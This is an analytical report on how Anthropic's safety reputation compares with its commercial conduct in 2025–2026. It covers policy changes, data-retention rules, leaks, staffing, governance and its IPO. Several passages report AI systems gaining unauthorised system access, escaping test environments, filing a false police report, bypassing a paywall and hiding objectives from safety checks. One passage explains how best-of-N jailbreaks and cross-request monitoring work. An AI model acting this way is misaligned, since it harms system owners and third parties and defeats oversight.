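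Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse and that the thresholds came from California law. He also said the company would revise the section on state law "to better match the intentions" of its published framework. The framework's position on state law was the strongest evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, and a weaker private draft makes that evidence less convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that in an emergency the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, and that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business first.

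Anthropic has an obvious interest in a slower procedure because it lost Fable in a single evening in June. But these critics accuse it of seeking rules too light to restrain it, which is the reverse of David Sacks's charge.

**That it is recklessly trying to amass power.** This is a claim about motive, and the documents can't settle it.

### Unsafe, or no safer than rivals?

The statement's conclusion, that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", is about absolute safety. The evidence on present models is fairly reassuring, since METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But Anthropic concedes much of the charge for future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, also called today's models low risk, but said it wasn't clear that Anthropic would solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend (reported in The Rundown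 AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). Anthropic also states in the RSP that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that dramatically accelerates research.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Even if they are right, Anthropic is not necessarily more careless than other labs, because the most careful lab could still be the most likely to cause a disaster if it is the furthest ahead.

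Independent graders have compared the labs more directly. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead. Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI and Meta each received a D. None of them scored above a D on plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, and considered every company's practices weak.

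These grades give much better support to the claim that Anthropic is more careful than xAI or Meta than to the claim that it is more careful than OpenAI. They also predate the new RSP, so they can't show whether Anthropic kept its lead after adopting it. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Their signatures are consistent with the institute's grades, because the highest was only a C+.

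A lawsuit filed in November treats the large labs as equally responsible. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the most alarming incident it describes, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. But it also alleges that Claude sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These are allegations, and a list of incidents doesn't show which lab has more of them relative to how much its models are used.

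Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, doesn't think it matters whether Anthropic is slightly better than its competitors. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that it does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by persuading people that a responsible company can do it safely. On this view, a more believable safety brand does more harm. The argument depends on whether the public would otherwise have demanded a halt, which nobody has measured.

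### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic had faced a similar choice between principle and competitiveness when seeking investment. In 2024 it reportedly refused money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

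Amodei distinguished between accepting purely financial investment from the Gulf and building large data centres there, which would give Gulf governments more control over AI. Anthropic's fundraising that September included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another round in February 2026, the same month as the new RSP. With both the Gulf money and the RSP, Anthropic gave up a restriction because competitors did not share it, and argued that staying at the frontier served its mission. An outsider can't easily tell that argument from ordinary commercial ambition, because both would lead to the same decision.

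Anthropic doesn't always put money first. It cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party despite the lost revenue, and it refused the Pentagon two days after publishing the new policy. Those decisions limited who may use Claude and for what. Anthropic has been much less willing to accept limits on its ability to keep building larger models, which the commitments it dropped would have imposed.

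### How customers reacted

There is no sign that businesses left Anthropic when it withdrew its most important promise about catastrophic risk, though some should have if they chose it because of such promises. Anthropic's biggest monthly gain in paid adoption on Ramp came in March, just after the change. The Pentagon dispute makes this a poor test, though, because Anthropic's refusal was much bigger news than the RSP change and may have won over people who would otherwise have been disappointed.

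Buyers also had little practical reason to object. A company that runs its software on Claude wants a reliable model that improves regularly, and a promise to stop training could interrupt those improvements. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the new policy "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Investors weren't deterred in November either. The day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, while more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

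## Outages, leaks and a data-retention dispute

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge deliberately, but it has also had accidents, including faulty answers, leaked files and models that broke into real computer systems. Its clearest loss of business came from a safety measure that worked as intended, a rule that let the company store its customers' data. Any loss from the accidents is less clear, although one might expect customers to react more severely to such lapses at a company that markets itself as trustworthy.

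### Faulty answers and outages

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. From August 25, a misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third fault caused some models to miss the most likely next word.

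Users complained for weeks, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly lowering quality at busy times. In a technical account on September 17, the company denied ever doing so and admitted that its own tests had missed the faults. It added that privacy controls had slowed the investigation because engineers couldn't freely read the conversations in which Claude had failed. Nobody published a count of lost customers, but Menlo's estimate of Anthropic's share of the coding market rose from 42% to 54% in the second half of the year.

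Anthropic's troubles in spring 2026 had two main causes. It had more customers than its computing power could serve, which led to outages and usage limits. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that new limits frustrated many customers. Anthropic had also made Claude Code worse through its own changes. In March it reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default to make it faster, and a bug later made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. In April an instruction to keep answers short hurt the quality of its code. Anthropic reversed all three changes by April 20 and explained them publicly. Ramp credited the company with responding swiftly, including by resetting everyone's usage limits. It expected a deal with SpaceX to ease the computing shortage for a while.

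Anthropic's paid adoption still rose 3.8 points in April. The growth may have caused some of the outages, since new customers put more load on the servers. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 points that month, so most of Anthropic's net gain must have come from businesses that were already paying for AI. OpenAI lost 2.9 points in the same month, and some of its customers may have left for reasons unrelated to Claude's reliability.

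### Leaks

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026. The first exposed the draft announcement of Mythos. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reports that the company blamed "human error". Five days later, on March 31, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code, about half a million lines. It again blamed human error and said no customer data or passwords had leaked. When it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove copies, it also got thousands of legitimate projects taken down by mistake. It then withdrew most of the requests.

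The leaked code was useful to competitors, but it didn't contain Claude itself, which runs on servers. Customers therefore had little to fear from either leak, and adoption rose the next month.

A third lapse was harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public position, because the company had just said publicly that the model involved, Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model without permission, through a contractor's access. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond that contractor's systems. Organisations still wanted the model, and Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June.

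### Claude in real computer systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company began an internal analysis, planned an independent review with METR and changed some of its alignment and security practices over the following month.

These incidents should have worried cautious buyers more than a leaked announcement did, because a bank that gives Claude access to its systems needs Claude to stay inside those systems. Yet regulated companies kept working with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published a month later, lists Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo among the banks whose security chiefs had helped design its new monitoring system. The list shows that some of the most cautious buyers in the country hadn't broken off talks, but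 because Anthropic chose whom to name, it doesn't show how many companies became more reluctant.

The advocacy groups' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents hacked another company's platform in the same month, so customers frightened by the news about Claude had no obviously safer lab to turn to.

### Training on consumer chats

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations by default. It then asked users of its free and paid consumer plans to choose whether to allow this, with a deadline about a month away that was later extended to October 8. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already set to allow training. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

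Critics objected that the window's design would lead many people to press the button without noticing the switch. Anthropic argued that the data would improve its models and its detection of harmful use. It did not publish the share of users who refused, and no survey measured how many left. Users who moved to ChatGPT would have gained little, because OpenAI also trained on consumer chats unless users opted out. Six months later, Claude's app was the most popular in the United States, and few of its new users seem to have minded the change.

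### Why Fable needed stored data

Anthropic tightened its terms for businesses when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The change affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept nothing. It made no difference to consumers or most businesses, whose data Anthropic already stored.

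The rule existed because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In a "best-of-N" jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If the safeguards stop each version 99.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 versions has a 92% chance of at least one success. Monitoring software can recognize those attempts as one attack if it has a month of records, but not if it checks each request alone and immediately deletes it.

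Stolen passwords cause a similar problem. If a criminal logs in as a hospital, each request appears to come from an approved customer, and the theft can be detected only by comparing the new activity with the hospital's usual activity. Anthropic also wanted to detect models that misbehave on their own over many sessions, a concern that the July incidents made more credible.

Anthropic tried to limit its own staff's access to conversations. They could read one only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations using tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they opened one.

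### The clash with zero data retention

These protections did not solve the customers' problem. A law firm that has told its clients that no outside company stores their documents would break that promise even if few people could read the stored copies. Anthropic later acknowledged that adding a company that holds data can mean notifying every customer, changing contracts and arranging new audits. Courts can also demand stored data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* cites the New York Times' copyright case, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

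Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that the new rule overrode any zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated. They could keep their old terms only by using Anthropic's older or less capable models.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the new models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles they haven't seen before, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions.

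In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business unless competitors adopted similar rules. They did not, and in late August OpenAI promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to spot misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI staff read them.

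This is a rare direct test of the race to the top. Anthropic adopted a costly safety measure, and its main rival, OpenAI, used the resulting discontent to compete for customers. But OpenAI also accepted that somebody has to look for patterns across many requests, and it promised software to do so. It may have been following Anthropic's lead or responding to the same attacks.

### Storing the data with the customer

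On September 1, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic gave way and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Each customer stores the record of its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of that record for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. It alerts the customer's security team if it finds any, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

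| | Zero data retention | June 2026 rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | Nowhere | With Anthropic, or in the customer's environment on Amazon's and Google's clouds | In the customer's own cloud account |
| How long it lasts | Deleted at once | At least 30 days | 30 days |
| Who reviews a warning | Nobody can review past requests | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff |
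| Can software compare requests over time? | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Wells Fargo said in Anthropic's announcement that the arrangement was exactly what it had asked for.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic's software still has to unlock and read the data to scan it, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that neither lab had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. Second, the alert goes to the customer, which is sensible if a thief or a rogue employee is misusing the account, but not if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces this danger by deciding who is eligible, and it can withdraw the arrangement from a customer that misuses it.

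The system also wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until it was. In June it had argued that some attacks can't be detected without stored data, but from September it accepted that limit on detection for these customers to keep or win their business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exception to a company's own internal applications, and the safeguards that check each request as it arrives stay on.

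*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic was still rolling out the option in phases, and 30-day storage remained the default for everyone else.

### What the rule cost

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problem in its S-1, but he doesn't give a figure for lost sales. The quarterly accounts give only a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter. It added $5.4 billion, or $1.4 billion less, in the third, when the retention rule was in force for most customers until September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between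 the two quarters, which leaves about $800 million of the difference unexplained.

There are several other explanations, so the retention rule shouldn't be blamed for all of that. But if it caused even a tenth, it cost $80 million in one quarter, about three times what the Pentagon contract could have paid in the same period. The rule may therefore have been a more expensive safety measure than the refusal, not counting the losses that the supply-chain designation threatened.

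The paid adoption rate is a poor measure of this loss. A law firm that rejected Fable but kept paying for an older Claude model would still count as a customer, and the loss would appear only in how much the firm spent.

Enforcing the rules against misuse may cost even more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers a disclosure in Anthropic's amended S-1. Customers the company had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth but didn't say when or by how much. Some of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since breaking commercial terms could mean reselling access, for example.

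### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Some slowdown was to be expected, since growth of 144% in three months could hardly have continued. But Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue than in the previous quarter, which a larger starting base can't explain.

The first version of the S-1 lacked full third-quarter results. In *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, Marcus (2026) treated the omission as a warning to buyers. Mowshowitz gave a more innocent explanation, that 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the required standard. The amended filing included the results a week later.

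Marcus had wanted to know how demand was holding up after the decline of "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as much AI as possible, and the spread of cheaper models. There were earlier signs of resistance to high bills. Ramp mentioned that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by spring, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a consultant whose client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The price cuts and discounts in the third quarter are consistent with this pressure. But tighter budgets should have hurt OpenAI too, and Kitson reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic that quarter.

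A cause that affected mainly Anthropic would fit better. It could be the product, since developers liked OpenAI's new models and disliked several of Claude's, or the retention rule, since OpenAI offered zero retention and Anthropic didn't. Both began to matter at about the same time, so the quarterly figures can't separate their effects. A summer lull is also possible, but it would have affected both companies.

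Lost trust is the least supported explanation of the slowdown. Anthropic reported the July incidents early in the quarter, but the commentators who tried to explain the slowdown pointed to products, prices and data storage instead. Existing customers did not leave in large numbers either. Rijo cites net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But that figure covers a whole year, and most of the increase probably came before the summer. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term computing, which it rents when customers or researchers need more than its long-term supply, so demand may still have exceeded what it could serve cheaply.

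### Are trusted companies punished harder?

Customers who chose Anthropic for its carefulness may feel deceived when it leaks its own source code, or they may forgive the leak as an uncharacteristic mistake. The lapses that most directly contradicted its brand, such as the unauthorised use of Mythos, had no visible effect on sales. The retention rule drove business away even though it fitted the brand. Buyers seem to have reacted much more to whether they could use the product than to whether Anthropic had lived up to its image.

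Its rival xAI, now SpaceXAI, made much weaker claims about safety and had a far worse scandal. In early January 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X.

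The scandal did not deter some large buyers. On January 12, in the middle of the outcry, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The company's paid adoption rate on Ramp also more than tripled between February and October. The company had few business customers to lose in January, so its later growth doesn't prove that the scandal was harmless.

Anthropic gained business customers after its leaks, and xAI gained them too, which suggests that buyers did not hold a safety brand to a higher standard. Governments punished xAI for the harm Grok did, although the company had never claimed to be especially careful. David Sacks, however, did use Anthropic's safety brand against it after the Fable jailbreak.

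## Recruiting staff and selling shares

Most of Anthropic's customers overlooked its lapses, but employees and investors have more reason to care what kind of company it is. An engineer who joins a lab gives it years of work, often for pay largely in shares, and an investor may hold shares for a decade. Many of Anthropic's first employees and investors worried about AI risk, but far more people later joined or invested for other reasons.

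### Hiring and retention

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers online. It reported that 80% of the people Anthropic hired stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

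The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that the retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was very small. If Anthropic hired 150 people in that period, its lead over DeepMind would be three people.

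Company size also affects the ratios. Suppose one lab has 4,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other in a year. Eighty people go to the smaller lab and 20 to the larger one, a ratio of 4 to 1, although engineers at both labs are equally willing to switch. SignalFire doesn't say whether it corrected for this. OpenAI and DeepMind were much larger than Anthropic, so their size may account for part of engineers' apparent preference for Anthropic.

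SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention figures for the labs. More recent data come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Zeki found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

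A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio even if its staff are not especially loyal, because it hires so many people. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. Starting from 100 people, Anthropic would therefore hire about 159 in a year and lose 7, while OpenAI would hire about 118 and lose 21. These numbers are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 only, but the gap is probably too wide for growth alone to explain.

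In summer 2025 Meta tested this loyalty when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made enormous offers to researchers at other labs. Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match them, because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and that people were staying anyway (summarised by OODA Loop). Of the 11 recruits Zuckerberg named in a memo to staff that June, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. These early results are consistent with what Amodei said, though OpenAI had more staff and Meta kept recruiting after the memo.

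If a safety brand lets a lab pay less, the savings could be large. In a hypothetical case where 100 researchers each stay for $5 million a year less than Meta would pay them, the lab saves $500 million a year. That is two and a half times the Pentagon contract's $200 million ceiling.

### Mission, money and colleagues

SignalFire explains Anthropic's success without mentioning safety. It credits a culture that welcomes unconventional thinkers, freedom for researchers, flexible working and the absence of "title politics". It also suggests that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and many use Claude. Some of that culture may come from the mission, but SignalFire has no data to separate the two.

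Engineers may instead have stayed at Anthropic for the money. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An engineer who held $10 million of shares at the first valuation and turned Meta down would have had well over $100 million at the second, even if new share issues had diluted the holding by a third. Nobody could have been sure of that gain in 2025, but people who work at a lab know how well its next model is going.

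Rising share prices don't fully explain why staff stay, since OpenAI's valuation was also climbing steeply and it still lost more of its staff. But the people in SignalFire's data worked at OpenAI through November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days. Some may have left because of that turmoil, whatever they thought about AI risk.

Frustration at DeepMind helps explain why so many researchers left. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also begun to delay some papers by six months and had moved most of the team behind AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, to other projects. This frustration explains why researchers left better than why they chose Anthropic, which keeps many of its own methods secret.

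Researchers may also join a lab to work with particular colleagues they admire. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. A lab that recruits one famous scientist, whether through its mission or for another reason, can attract several more who simply want to keep working with that person.

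Where people went after leaving DeepMind is the best evidence that safety was not most people's main concern. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's graders had given Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Meta a D. If safety had guided most of these moves, Meta should have attracted far fewer people than OpenAI. A minority may still have chosen Anthropic for its mission, and a small group of unusually good researchers could matter a great deal.

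When the restrictions on selling newly listed shares end, Anthropic's retention rate will be better evidence of why employees stay. According to Semafor, the offering made thousands of people millionaires. Once they can sell freely, they will have less financial reason to stay. If retention remains high, the mission or the work itself will be a more convincing explanation.

### Joining for safety and leaving over it

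Some people have moved to Anthropic because of safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He left Anthropic after about six months.

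Other researchers with a safety background have chosen differently. Lilian Weng, who once led safety research at OpenAI, left the startup Thinking Machines in summer 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

People who join a company because they fear AI are also more likely to leave when they think the company has become part of the danger. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying that people there often faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't accuse the company of any specific wrongdoing. Two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

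Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left on more hostile terms. He quit in September 2026, warning that Anthropic was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. Nolan writes that Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to the protesters outside its headquarters.

Leike could leave OpenAI for a lab he considered more careful. Someone who leaves Anthropic over safety has few such options, which may be one reason Coxon ended up at a protest instead of a competitor. Anthropic's brand also made his resignation more newsworthy, because a researcher who calls a company reckless attracts less attention if the company never claimed to be careful.

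There is no sign that these resignations lost Anthropic much business or caused a wider exodus. Hiring may change the company more. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its original culture. The company also doesn't need its salespeople to believe in its mission, and SignalFire's 2026 report found that frontier labs in general had come to resemble large technology companies, with similar proportions of people in sales, marketing and design.

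### From worried backers to general investors

Anthropic's investors changed in much the same way. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on the dangers of AI, was among the first, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* mentions. He led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022.

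Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and its administrators had to sell its assets. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX held roughly 8% of Anthropic, which institutional buyers bought in 2024 for a reported $884 million. Shares bought partly out of concern about AI therefore passed to funds looking for a return.

By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The first two rounds make up about half a percent of that, and not all the investors in them were worried about AI. But Anthropic had no product when it raised that money, so its mission probably mattered more to investors then than it did later. The founders' record also mattered. Several had helped build GPT-3, and an investor who didn't care about safety might still have backed them. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has raised billions without a product, suggests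 that a safety identity and a famous founder can still be enough to attract investors.

The largest later investors were Anthropic's suppliers. Augment puts Amazon's commitments at up to $33 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Google had promised in April to invest up to $40 billion more, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. These companies sell cloud services or chips to Anthropic, so some of their money returns to them as sales. That would give them a reason to invest even if they thought Anthropic's safety work was worthless.

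### Who controls the company

Anthropic's founders wanted to take this money without letting investors decide how the company handles dangerous AI. They combined a legal form that lets directors put safety before profit, an outside trust that chooses most of the directors, and extra votes for themselves.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission. This duty gives some legal protection to a director who delays a profitable model on safety grounds, but the law doesn't require the delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public harmed by a model could sue for damages on other grounds, but not for the directors' neglect of the mission.

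The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can't order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The share pays no dividends and has no other economic value, so the founders' control doesn't depend on how much of their own stock they keep. Anthropic describes the structure as "novel" on the cover of its S-1, where it sets out these rights.

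| Group | What it votes on | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the board | The founders and employees together |
| Founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them, but the Trust chooses most directors |
| Employees | Certain limited matters | They need the founders to overrule the Trust |
| Ordinary shareholders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | The founders |
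| Business partners with non-voting shares | Almost nothing | Not applicable |

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the employees' help. If he is right, Anthropic's hiring affects how well the Trust could restrain the company. Suppose the trustees appointed directors who wanted to hold back a new model for a year. Employees who had joined to prevent a catastrophe might support the directors, while employees whose savings were mostly in Anthropic shares might side with founders who wanted to release it.

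Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only after enough of them have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's recent appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, fits that description, since he knows a great deal about financial crises but is not known for work on AI.

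Investors who buy ordinary shares therefore have little say over safety. They can't force the company to release models faster or to be more careful.

### Safety in the prospectus

On the morning of the listing, Daniela Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Anthropic makes a similar claim in its prospectus, but there it also has to warn buyers about risks to the business. Nolan reports that these risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages. They include the political backlash described earlier and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic acknowledges exists "within our organization".

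Anthropic also warns of more specific risks. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work or the training of its successors. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". An AI disaster could also cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

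The risk of human extinction gives investors no financial reason to choose one company's shares over another's, because extinction would make them all worthless. This is true even for an investor who accepts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. A smaller disaster is more relevant to the share price. If Claude helped criminals shut down a hospital network, Anthropic could face uninsured claims while the rest of the stock market was unaffected. An investor who thought Anthropic's safeguards were better than its competitors' should pay more for its shares for that reason alone.

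Anthropic doesn't make this argument as forcefully as it could. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. His reading suggests that Anthropic's advisers thought a public commitment to costly caution would put investors off. But lawyers write much of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so its tone is weak evidence of what investors wanted.

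### The offering and the share price

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion, above the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in June. Trading began on November 19, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives that day's opening and closing prices.

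| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| December 3, close | About $121 | Nearly $2.2 trillion |

These values are based on about 18 billion shares, including some that Anthropic may have to issue later. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a much lower value at the same closing price, which implies about 13 billion shares. Because the share counts differ, the share price is the safer guide to how investors' opinion changed.

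That opinion changed quickly. On November 24, five days after the listing, the shares closed below the $83 offering price after falling as low as $75.61 during the day (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, mentions a wider fall in technology shares and a valuation of about 40 times the past year's sales. A filing also showed that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold more than $280 million of stock. Some investors reacted badly to this, though the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and would have to sell shares to do so.

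ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reports that after the fall, the shares rose for five consecutive days to December 3. They closed that day up 8.3%, at a record high, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. An investor who bought at the offering price had gained about 46% in two weeks.

### Did anyone pay extra for safety?

Revenue growth explains a large part of the valuation. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The company also lost $104 billion in the first nine months, but much of that was an accounting charge. Investors had lent it money through notes convertible into shares, and when the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

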